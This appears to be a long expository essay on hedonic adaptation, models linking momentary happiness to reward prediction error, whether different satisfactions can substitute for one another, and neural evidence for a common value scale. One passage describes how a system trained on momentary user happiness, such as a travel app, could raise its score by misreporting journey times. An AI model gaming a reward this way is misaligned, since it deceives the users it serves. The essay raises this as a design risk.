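Panel studies interview the same people year after year, so they can show a rise or fall and any recovery from it. Lindqvist and colleagues compare their results with estimates that Clark and Georgellis published in 2012 from a long-running British panel. Within a year, unemployment, marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse and the birth of a child all had large effects compared with the long-run effect of $100,000 in lottery winnings. Between 5 and 17 years later, all of these effects except that of unemployment were much smaller and closer to that of the lottery money.

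People in the British data seem to adapt almost completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood and parenthood, although the long-run estimates are too imprecise to show whether a small effect remains. They show little sign of adapting to unemployment, and the same appears to be true of disability. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), Richard Lucas followed people in German and British panels before and after they became disabled, and found a moderate to large drop in life satisfaction with little recovery. Adaptation to extra money is somewhere in between, with a small gain in satisfaction that persists.

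The panels are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the lottery study because people don't marry or lose their jobs at random. People who divorce, for example, may have been growing unhappier for years. But in both the panels and the lottery study, how much people appear to adapt depends on the circumstance and on whether researchers ask about feelings or about life as a whole. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (2012), by Maike Luhmann and colleagues, pooled 188 publications and found that most events affected people's evaluations of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings.

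An unemployed person may fail to adapt because unemployment keeps producing new bad events, such as another rejected application or a bill she can't pay, whereas a marriage brings fewer surprises after the first few years. If so, satisfaction depends mainly on how events compare with what the person expected, and surveys taken years apart are a poor way to study that.

### Momentary happiness in a gambling game

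Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied expectations over minutes instead of years. They had 26 people play a 150-round game in a brain scanner. In each round, the player chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and learned the gamble's result six seconds later. Every two or three rounds, the player moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a scale from 0 to 100. Players began with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

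Their ratings did move a good deal during the game, and this equation described the movements best:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current round, and each sum runs over all rounds j up to t. CR is the sure amount, if the player took it. EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, if the player gambled. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's result minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much CR, EV and RPE each matter, and w₀ is the person's baseline, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats as a set point for happiness.

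The γ in this equation is a forgetting factor for past rewards, not the discount factor for future rewards. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five rounds ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. For most players, anything more than ten rounds old had almost no effect.

The weights imply that a prize adds less to satisfaction when the player expected more. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give weights of 0.52 for sure amounts, 0.35 for expected value and 0.80 for prediction error, for ratings on a standardised scale. If a player wins £2 on a gamble with expected value E, the round adds 0.35E for the expectation and 0.80 × (2 − E) for the surprise, for a total of 1.60 − 0.45E.

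- If the gamble was an even chance of winning or losing £2, then E = 0 and the win adds 1.60.
- If it was an even chance of £2 or nothing, then E = 1 and the win adds 1.15.
- If it was an even chance of £2 or £1, then E = 1.50 and the win adds about 0.93.

The player receives £2 each time but is about 40% less pleased in the last case than in the first. Losing the £2-or-nothing gamble adds 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, though the player is no poorer than before the round.

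Low expectations have a downside in this model, because looking forward to a prize is pleasant too. In another experiment with 21 people, the researchers hid the results of half the gambles. Players were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value, even when they never learned how it turned out.

The equation captures only part of the treadmill, because players in this model forget old rewards but never get used to a steady supply of new ones. The weights on all past rounds add up to 1 / (1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, so if a player takes a sure £1 in every round, happiness settles about 0.52 × 2.6 ≈ 1.3 above the baseline and stays there as long as the payments continue. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would adapt to a lasting change if their expectations kept updating, but their game could not test this because its odds stayed the same throughout.

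### How well the happiness equation holds up

The basic pattern appeared again among 22 people who could see their total earnings at all times, which makes it unlikely that players were just guessing how much they had won, and among 18,420 people who played a shorter version for points on their phones. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck et al., 2021) reports a preregistered replication. FORRT's replication record for the original paper, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists that replication as successful, with the original results mostly confirmed.

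It is less clear that expectations help explain the ratings beyond recent rewards. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data from 17,658 players. For a typical player, the equation explained 47% of the variation in happiness, while a simple sum of recent rewards explained 46%. They point out that the average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the surprise and the reward were nearly the same number. The phone data are therefore a poor test of whether expectations matter.

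The experiment with hidden results is better, although it was small. When the researchers entered the reward and the expectation as separate terms, a larger reward made players happier and a larger expectation made the same result less pleasing. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players' happiness tracked how surprising it was to win, which helped them learn which option was better. It did not track surprises about the size of the reward, which taught them nothing useful. If that is right, the 2014 equation uses the wrong kind of surprise, though expectations still matter.

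### Happiness as the difference from expected value

Daswani and Leike propose a definition of happiness for artificial agents, and leave aside whether such agents feel anything. Their definition covers the agent's whole future, not just the current round:

happiness = r + γV̂(after) − V̂(before)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of the value of its situation, before and after the step. The whole expression is the reward prediction error, which Daswani and Leike divide into payout and good news. In their example, a plane passenger receives a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The payout is better than she expected, but the news about her future is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

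They have a formal reason for not equating happiness with reward. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every reward that the can-collecting robot receives. No policy becomes better or worse relative to any other, so the robot faces the same problem as before. Yet if its happiness were its reward, it would become much happier. Under the definition above, the extra 5 stops affecting the robot's happiness once its estimates have adjusted.

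Adaptation follows from this definition. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the true value of its situation is 10. If it starts out expecting nothing, its happiness at the first step is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. When its estimate has risen to 5, its happiness is 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5. When the estimate reaches 10, its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The reward hasn't changed, but the agent now expects it. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent with correct estimates has an expected happiness of zero, however rich or poor its environment. Good or bad luck can still make such an agent happy or unhappy at a particular step, but these effects average out.

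Daswani and Leike's definition implies a complete hedonic treadmill, so evidence against complete adaptation counts against it. A person who has been disabled for years presumably has a fairly accurate idea of what her days will be like, so the definition predicts that her average happiness will have returned to its earlier level. People also don't report neutral happiness on average; the mean in the Swedish survey was 7.1 out of 10. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that their definition does not explain why people have different baselines. They suggest biological differences, or that people learn to use the word "happy" relative to what is normal for them.

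The idea is more plausible if it applies only to momentary feelings. A person asked how satisfied she is with her life may report something closer to V̂, her estimate of how good her situation is, and there is no reason for that estimate to return to zero. This would explain why lottery money raised life satisfaction more than happiness, and why disability has a lasting effect on life satisfaction. But this explanation fits the evidence only loosely, because people answering the Swedish happiness question were asked to consider everything, not just how they felt at that moment.

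### When adaptation helps a learner

If adaptation leaves people dissatisfied, it is natural to ask why they have it at all. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested the idea that it helps them learn. They built simulated agents that learned from a mixture of three quantities:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first is the reward r from the task. The second compares that reward with Q, the agent's estimate of the value of its action, which changes as the agent learns. The third compares the reward with ρ, an aspiration level that the designer chooses. The researchers searched many settings of the weights and ρ to find the agents that collected the most task reward, and treated f as each agent's happiness.

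Most agents moved around a 7 × 7 grid with walls, some harmful squares, and one food square worth 1 per visit. The table shows the average total task reward that the best agent of each type collected.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may stay on it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, agent moves to a random square after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
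| Food moves to another corner every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helped because it made the agents explore. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on every empty square, so it quickly learns to assign low values to the squares it has visited and tries new ones. An agent that learns only from the task reward gets 0 on every empty square until it finds the food, so the values it learns don't favor new squares over old ones.

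Expectation helped most when the food moved. In a simpler version of the task, an agent that learned only from the task reward came to value the food square at 100. When the food disappeared, the agent kept waiting there for a very long time before it unlearned that value. For an agent with both expectation and aspiration, the value of the food square settled at about 1. When the food disappeared, this agent was quickly disappointed and left to look elsewhere.

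These benefits depended on a well-chosen aspiration level. If it was too low, agents were satisfied with empty squares and might never find the food. If it was too high, they rated every square so low that they learned poor routes. On a larger grid, even the best of the agents that had only an aspiration level sometimes began to avoid the food, because eating sent it back to squares it had learned to rate low. Adding expectation corrected this and raised the average total from 103 to 130.

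When agents chose between ten options of almost equal value, those with an aspiration level did no better than those without one, but were less happy throughout. When the options kept changing, agents that steadily raised their aspiration level collected the most reward but grew less happy. Across the simulations, the agents that performed best tended to be moderately unhappy.

These simulations do not establish that human dissatisfaction evolved for this purpose. The designer set each aspiration level after an extensive search, whereas people have to form their own, often by looking at their neighbours. The agents that learned from the task reward alone explored mostly by acting at random, which is easy to beat. In the basic ten-option task, Dubey and colleagues also ran a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty, and it collected more reward (4,876) than the best agent with aspirations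 (4,796). The simulations show that comparing rewards with expectations can be useful, but there are other ways to get the same benefit.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In those simulations, a designer decided what counted as reward. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals and proposes that it should choose those with the highest expected prediction error. Such an agent looks for things that will turn out better than it currently expects.

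In Gershman's set-up, the agent picks a goal and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches it. The expected prediction error, U, is the average discounted total of all the prediction errors the agent will meet along the way. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards in successive situations s₀, s₁, s₂, the first three terms of that total are:

δ₀ = R₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γR₁ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

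γ²δ₂ = γ²R₂ + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

When these are added up, +γV̂(s₁) in the first line cancels −γV̂(s₁) in the second, +γ²V̂(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the list. Only the rewards and the very first estimate remain. The average of the discounted rewards is the true value V, so

U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

or true value minus estimated value. The cancellation requires the agent to keep its estimates fixed while it adds up the errors, and the estimates must not grow without limit.

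Suppose one goal has a true value of 0.9 and the agent estimates it correctly, while another has a true value of 0.5 that the agent estimates at 0.2. An agent that maximises value picks the first goal, but one that maximises expected prediction error picks the second, because the error is 0.3 there and zero for the first. This is how Gershman explains why people lose interest in a maze once they have solved it. An agent that only maximised value would keep walking the same winning route as long as the maze rewarded it.

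Because people return to things they know are good, Gershman also considers a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α runs from 0 (only surprise matters) to 1 (only value matters). In the example, the agent switches to the well-known goal once α is above about 0.43.

Gershman cites the 1978 lottery study and the experiments on repeated foods as evidence of adaptation that fits this theory. The lottery study is too small to support much, as explained above. The food experiments fit the theory poorly, because the students already knew what chicken tasted like, and their liking for it fell within one meal. Expectations that had become accurate also would not explain why people enjoy chicken again the following week. The theory better explains another finding Gershman cites, that people prefer payments that rise over time even when the total is lower. Rising payments keep producing good surprises, at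 least for someone whose expectations lag behind.

A more basic difficulty is that if an agent can tell a goal will turn out better than its estimate, it could raise the estimate, and the expected surprise would vanish. The agent therefore needs a separate way to predict where its estimates are too low. Gershman notes that an agent has to anticipate good surprises when it chooses goals, and says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

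### Where happiness and reward come apart

All of these models represent momentary happiness as a single number separate from the reward, but an agent does not always have to choose between the two. Daswani and Leike's happiness is the same prediction error that Gershman adds up, so the same cancellation applies. Over a whole life, an agent's discounted total happiness is its return minus the value it expected at the start. That starting expectation is the same whatever the agent does next, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest expected total happiness.

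Total happiness and return can rank lives differently when an agent can choose its expectations. A life with a return of 6 that began with an expectation of 3 has a happiness total of 3, while a life with a return of 10 that began with an expectation of 10 has a total of 0. Gershman's agent faces this kind of comparison whenever it chooses between goals. Dubey and colleagues also faced it when they compared agents with different aspiration levels, and the happiest agents were not the ones that collected the most reward. Daswani and Leike describe the extreme case, an agent whose estimates are always lower than the worst possible outcome. It is happy at every step but has no sensible basis for deciding what to do.

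This makes reports of momentary happiness risky to use alone as a reward. For example, a travel app that learns from how pleased its users are when they arrive could improve its score by finding faster routes, or by telling everyone that the journey will take twenty minutes longer than it will. People's answers about their lives as a whole would be harder to manipulate this way, but they move so little that even $100,000 shifts them by less than a tenth of a point.

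The models also leave open whether people have one reward signal or several. Each starts from a reward that is already a single number, such as pounds won or food found, and describes how expectations change its effect. That is reasonable for a gambling game in which only money is at stake. None of the experiments tested whether a pleasant surprise about money could make up for a disappointment about a friend.

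## Whether one kind of satisfaction can make up for another

Money can make up for a quarrel with a friend if some sum would leave a person as satisfied as she was before the quarrel. Economists call this substitution. The amount of one good that just compensates for losing a little of another is called the marginal rate of substitution. This rate can change with circumstances. Someone who is well rested might give up an hour's sleep for an evening with friends, but refuse to when exhausted. Some losses may have no such rate, because no amount of company would make up for hardly sleeping.

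A single number can represent the satisfaction of someone who refuses every bargain of this kind, as a small example shows. The table gives scores from 0 to 10 for company and rest in each of three weeks, along with the results of three different rules for combining each week's two scores into one.

| Week | Sum of scores | Sum of square roots | Lower score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 5, rest 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |
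| Company 9, rest 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Company 10, rest 2 | 12 | 4.58 | 2 |

If the scores are added, a point of company always replaces a point of rest. If their square roots are added, each further point adds less than the one before, so 5 and 5 gives a higher total than 9 and 1. Enough company can still compensate for poor rest, as it does in the last week. If only the lower score counts, extra company does nothing for a person who is short of rest. All three rules produce one number, so evidence that needs cannot replace one another counts against simple addition but not against a single scale.

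### Balanced needs

Much of the evidence comes from research on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy (a sense of choosing what they do), competence and relatedness (closeness to others). Sheldon and Niemiec (2006), in *It's Not Just the Amount That Counts*, tested whether it matters how evenly the three needs are satisfied, in addition to the total. They measured unevenness by adding up the differences between each pair of scores. Scores of 4, 4 and 4 and scores of 6, 4 and 2 both total 12, but the differences add up to 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. In four studies, among people with the same total, those with more even scores reported higher well-being. The studies included daily diaries and reports from observers, so the result does not depend on a single questionnaire.

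These are all correlations, and an unhappy person may come to see one part of her life as especially bad. Even if balance raises well-being, diminishing returns would be enough to explain it. Under the square-root rule, scores of 4, 4 and 4 give 6.00, while scores of 6, 4 and 2 give 5.86. So the finding is a reason to doubt simple addition, but it is weak evidence on whether a large gain in satisfaction of one need could make up for a loss in another.

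Tay and Diener (2011) looked at a wider range of needs in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, using survey answers from 123 countries. Meeting basic needs such as food and shelter was most closely associated with how people evaluated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely associated with pleasant feelings. The needs made largely separate contributions, and people whose basic needs were unmet still seemed to benefit from friends and respect. This looks like partial substitution, though these results are also correlations. Friendship might restore a poor person's mood without restoring her opinion of her life, so whether it makes up for poverty would depend on which of the two the survey asks about.

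A more direct approach is to look for people who do very well while lacking something they supposedly need. Ding and Kuvaas (2025) did this in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary?* using necessary condition analysis, which checks for an empty corner in a scatter plot. If nobody with low autonomy reports high vigour at work, whatever else they have, autonomy is necessary for high vigour. The researchers surveyed 550 employees in Germany, and surveyed another 417 in Britain and the United States more than once. The three needs generally appeared necessary for life satisfaction, vigour and two kinds of motivation. Their limiting effect was strongest for vigour and interest in the work itself.

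That is closer to the lower-score rule in the table. It would mean that an employee with no say over her work could not reach the highest levels of vigour through good colleagues alone, though they might still help her at lower levels. But an empty corner can have other causes. People in a low mood may give low answers to every question, and a rare but possible combination may not turn up among a few hundred employees.

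### Varied days

If different kinds of satisfaction add something that more of one kind cannot, varied days should be better than uniform ones. In *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect* (2020), Heller, Shi and colleagues tracked the phones of 122 young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months. Every other day, participants rated how happy, excited, strong, relaxed and attentive they felt. The researchers measured variety by roaming entropy, which is higher when a person visits more places and divides the day more evenly among them. A day split equally between four places has twice the entropy of a day split equally between two.

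People reported better moods on days with higher roaming entropy, even after the researchers allowed for distance travelled, weather and day of the week. Roaming entropy was not linked to negative feelings. When the analysis also included the number of places a person visited for the first time in the study, that number still predicted mood, but roaming entropy no longer did. So any benefit seems to come more from visiting new places than from dividing time evenly among familiar ones.

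The study cannot establish cause. Visiting new places one day predicted a better mood the next, but a good mood also predicted visiting more new places the next day, and Heller and colleagues call for experiments that change one or the other directly. The study is also rather indirect evidence about substitution, because a person can visit six cafés in a day and get the same kind of satisfaction from each, or stay at home and get different kinds from work, music and a long conversation.

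### Whether people choose what would make them happiest

If all kinds of satisfaction could be exchanged at some rate, happiness or life satisfaction would be the obvious candidate for the common scale. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people's choices follow it. They gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, though some respondents answered only one of the two questions. One scenario compared a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only 6. Over about 250 working nights a year, the better-paid job means 375 fewer hours of sleep, so anyone who takes it is accepting at most $160 before tax for each hour of sleep lost.

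The table shows the percentage of respondents whose choices matched their predictions. The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Decision and respondents | Same option for both | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, patients in a waiting room | 87 | 12 | 1 |
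| Sleep or income, national US sample | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Sleep or income, students | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Interesting or practical career, students | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| Apple or orange, students | 95 | 3 | 2 |

Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. The mismatches were systematic. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. People's own expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, but their expected sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status all explained some of what it did not. Predicted life satisfaction matched choices more closely than predicted happiness did.

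Hypothetical choices may differ from real ones. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes the same group's later study of a real choice with more at stake, in which students from 23 medical schools ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. Their rankings implied noticeably different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their expected happiness did. Expected life satisfaction again came closer to matching the trade-offs in their choices.

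These results make it unlikely that people base all their choices on happiness as surveys measure it, but they could still be using a broader scale that includes happiness among other things. The students who expected to be happier in an interesting career but chose a practical one may have judged that the gain in status or security outweighed the loss of happiness.

### Weighting many aspects into one index

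The same economists have tried to estimate this broader scale. In Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, the starting assumption is that utility depends on a list of aspects of well-being, w₁, w₂ and so on, such as health or family happiness. A small change in a person's life then changes her index by

change in index = m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + m₃Δw₃ + …

where Δw is the change in an aspect and m is its marginal utility, the amount that one more point of it adds. The rate of exchange between two aspects is the ratio of their m's. If a point of health has a weight of 0.6 and a point of happiness 0.4, it takes 1.5 points of happiness to make up for losing one of health.

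To estimate the weights, the researchers asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of bundles, each with a little more of some aspects of well-being and less of others. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects of family, health, security, values and freedom. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) extended the list to 126 aspects and collected over a million choices from 3,358 people. Family well-being, financial security and health had the highest weights. The weights differed a great deal between people in the same demographic group, and people's current levels of well-being explained a good part of the difference.

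The last result is consistent with a scale on which the value of gaining more of something depends on how much a person already has. It also limits the use of fixed weights, because the formula holds for small changes from a person's current state. An index that used the same rate for everyone, 1.5 points of happiness for each point of health, would be inaccurate for someone who had lost most of her health.

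Large surveys of this kind are a good way to estimate people's rates of exchange, but they assume that people have such rates. A respondent with no view about how to weigh freedom against security still contributes to the average when she picks an answer. In the 2012 survey, for instance, the choice scale had six points and no middle, so nobody could answer that the options were equally good or impossible to compare.

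### Hiring a researcher or a teacher

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is generally no higher value on which different values can be compared. They start from the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering value. For example, two cars can be compared for economy or speed, and chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights. Two values are incommensurable if no such higher value exists for comparing them.

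The main example is a university choosing between two candidates for a post. Candidate A has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. A leads by 22 points in research and trails by 3 in teaching.

If one point of teaching were worth k points of h-index, A would be the better candidate whenever 3k is less than 22, or k is below about 7.3. A committee that hires A behaves as if k were below that value. Walasek and Brown claim that no value of k is correct, because "academic quality" isn't a further quantity that research and teaching both contribute to. The committee can choose the better researcher or the better teacher, but it has no basis for deciding that 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

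Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value, such as teaching ability. Suppose that an increase of one standard deviation in extraversion improves a person's teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, and the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one standard deviation higher than another on extraversion and 1.5 lower on conscientiousness is then the better teacher, because the gain of 0.7 is larger than the loss of 0.6. The weights would be different for research, and Walasek and Brown hold that the two sets cannot be combined.

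The argument depends most on the premise that no covering value is universal. Walasek and Brown admit that this is hard to prove, but argue that it explains otherwise puzzling behaviour. For example, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available at the time, and their judgments of how large a fine a wrongdoer deserves are erratic. Reported well-being has at least three distinguishable components, and income predicts some of them better than others. Similarly, the large Swedish lottery study found that prizes raised life satisfaction more than happiness.

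This is reasonable evidence that people do not read prices off a stable internal scale. It is weaker evidence that no scale exists, because people who had one but consulted it carelessly would also give erratic prices. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that the separate components of well-being could also all contribute to one overall judgement.

They also point out that a person's covering value can change with her bodily state. Someone picks sorbet over chips when she is thirsty, and chips over sorbet when she is hungry. This reversal is not irrational, and it does not require hunger and thirst to share a scale. The soup eater who turns to fruit could be changing covering values in the same way.

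### From ranks to inconsistency

People without a common scale for different values have little use for anything more precise than ranks. To choose the better teacher, a committee only needs to know who comes first. Knowing that the gap is 3 points would help if the committee could compare it with the gap in research, but without a common scale it can't. So when several values matter at once, a chooser must either go by one of them or count how many values each option wins on.

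Counting wins causes trouble, as an example of Walasek and Brown's with three apartments shows. In this table, 1 is best.

| | Rank on size | Rank on location | Rank on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Apartment 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent. Apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. If a person prefers whichever apartment is better on two of the three criteria, their preferences form a cycle and no apartment is best.

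A longer version has seven attributes. Apartment 1 is best on three of them, and apartments 2 and 3 are best on two each, so apartment 1 looks like the winner. If somebody else then rents apartment 2, apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on four of the seven attributes, so the chooser now prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1 only because apartment 2 is no longer available.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that problems like these are not peculiar to one method of counting. He was concerned with voters, but the mathematics is the same if attributes take the place of voters. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

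- It produces a complete overall ranking with no circles, whatever the separate rankings are.
- The order of any two options depends only on how the attributes rank those two.
- If every attribute ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single attribute settles every comparison regardless of the rest.

Walasek and Brown go too far when they conclude that incommensurable values make inconsistent choices inevitable. A person who always rents the apartment with the best location breaks the last condition but is consistent, and choosing by a single value is one of the two strategies they say people use. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that takes several values into account, uses only ranks, and can never produce inconsistent choices. Even someone who counts wins may go for years without meeting a set of apartments that forms a circle. Walasek and Brown also think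 that it is usually clear in daily life which value matters, and that choosers can avoid the theorem's result if they have more than ranks to go on.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers, Chang in particular, have developed a different argument against a single scale that makes no assumptions about how people choose. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (2025) gives the example of successful careers as a lawyer and as a health economist. Neither career seems better, yet they do not seem equally good. The small-improvement argument tests whether they are equal.

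1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $500 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The law career with the extra $500 is still not better than the career in health economics.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.

It follows that the two careers are not equally good, even though neither is better than the other. If each career had a number for its overall value, either one number would be higher or the two would be the same. A single scale therefore cannot represent the comparison.

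Chang thinks the careers can still be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". One of her reasons is that a brilliant composer is plainly better than a terrible sculptor, so the two can be compared. If the sculptor improves by tiny steps until he is as great as Michelangelo, it would be strange for one tiny step to make comparison impossible. Critics reply that tiny steps cause the same puzzle for any vague word, such as "bald", and that "better" may just be vague. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* likewise separates measuring from comparing. Justice has no unit like the metre, but people can still judge that one policy is more just than another.

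The third premise is the questionable one, because a person might deny that the extra $500 settles the matter only because she does not know enough. If she thinks law might suit her much better than economics or much worse, adding $500 to the law salary will not settle which career is better. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* accepts that more information would help in such a case. But uncertainty does not fully explain her hesitation. If she thought the two possibilities exactly balanced, the extra $500 should tip her choice towards law, even though she still would not know which career was better. Uncertainty is also a weak explanation when the choice is between simple tastes. A person who has just eaten some strawberry ice cream and some lemon tart has little left to learn about which she enjoyed more, yet she may still not be swayed by a slightly larger scoop.

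Some experimental evidence suggests that people themselves distinguish between options that are equally good and options they cannot compare. Walasek and Brown describe experiments in which participants compared apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants could answer that they "cannot compare" the apartments, as well as choosing one or calling them equal, and they gave this answer almost 20% of the time. These answers mostly replaced answers of indifference. The result suggests that surveys which offer only indifference hide a good deal of hesitation, but it does not show what causes it. A better test would slightly lower one rent in the pairs that people called equal or incomparable and see whether they then had a preference.

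### Whether people set rates of exchange anyway

The most obvious objection to incommensurability is that people constantly choose between unlike things, and often find it easy. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, so she can apparently weigh her own life against the pregnancy. Walasek and Brown answer that she could make the same choice without any weighing, by following a simple rule such as ignoring all risks below some threshold.

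Their answer works for this one choice but would have trouble with a series of choices. The same woman might refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk of miscarriage to cure a headache but accept it to cure the infection. A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the illness is hard to distinguish from an exchange rate. Walasek and Brown also dispute that brain imaging has found a common scale and that evolution must have supplied one. Natural selection could have given people a taste for sweet drinks and a taste for symmetrical faces without giving them any way to trade one for the other.

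People may instead have no permanent scale and build one when they need it. The hiring committee could divide the gap between A and B on each measure by the range among all applicants. If h-indices run from 20 to 70 and teaching ratings from 3 to 8, A leads by 22 out of 50, or 0.44, and B leads by 3 out of 5, or 0.60, so B gets the job. People seem to do something similar with ranks. Walasek and Brown cite evidence that a mug seems a good deal when its quality is near the top of the range for mugs and its price is near the bottom.

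A scale of this kind lets one good make up for another, but the rate of exchange depends on which other options are available. If one more person applies, with an average h-index and a teaching rating of 1, the teaching range grows from 5 to 7. B's teaching lead then shrinks to 3 out of 7, or 0.43, and the committee hires A instead, though neither candidate has changed and nobody wants the newcomer. Fixing the ranges before seeing any applicants would keep the rate between research and teaching consistent, but the committee would be choosing that rate.

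## One value scale or several reward signals in the brain

Evolution may have given the brain a single scale for comparing unlike rewards, such as a drink and a sum of money, whereas the hiring committee had to choose how to weigh research against teaching. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency. If the brain has one, some neurons should respond to how much a reward is worth to the animal, whatever its kind. Even then, the brain could learn about food and water from separate signals.

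### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Much of the case for a common currency comes from experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. The Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) describes how Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity depended on the value a monkey gave to each juice. The researchers worked out these values by varying the amounts on offer. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of water, a drop of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a drop of water.

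*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron in that experiment. Offer value cells followed the value of one particular juice, chosen value cells followed the value of the juice the monkey picked, and taste cells showed only which juice it picked. Chosen value cells are the best candidates for a common currency, because in the example they would respond equally to two drops of grape juice and six of water. The cells' responses did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

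Later experiments found orbitofrontal neurons whose activity also reflected delay, probability and effort. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity reflected the value implied by this trade. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) found in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* that these signals also varied with satiety for particular rewards when monkeys chose between pairs of rewards.

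The neurons that tracked the value of apple juice responded to it in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. This matters because choices can go in a circle, as they did with the three apartments, only if an option's value depends on the alternatives. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods significantly more often than healthy volunteers did.

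Brain activity can track value without influencing choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) tested whether activity in that region does influence choice. Two monkeys saw one offer of juice and then another, and a very weak electric current passed through the region during one of the two offers. Current during the first offer had little effect. Current during the second, when the monkeys could first compare the two, made their choices more erratic. It did not change how much of one juice they treated as equal to the other, on average, nor did it slow them down or cause more failed trials. This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare values, at least when both options are juice.

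*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports, however, that offer value cells adjust to the range of values available, so a given firing rate does not always represent the same value. Suppose a cell fires at most 20 times a second. If offers run from 0 to 4 drops, each drop adds 5 spikes a second, but if they run from 0 to 10 drops, each adds only 2. When the hiring committee rescaled its measures in this way, one weak applicant was enough to change its decision. But changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage in the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

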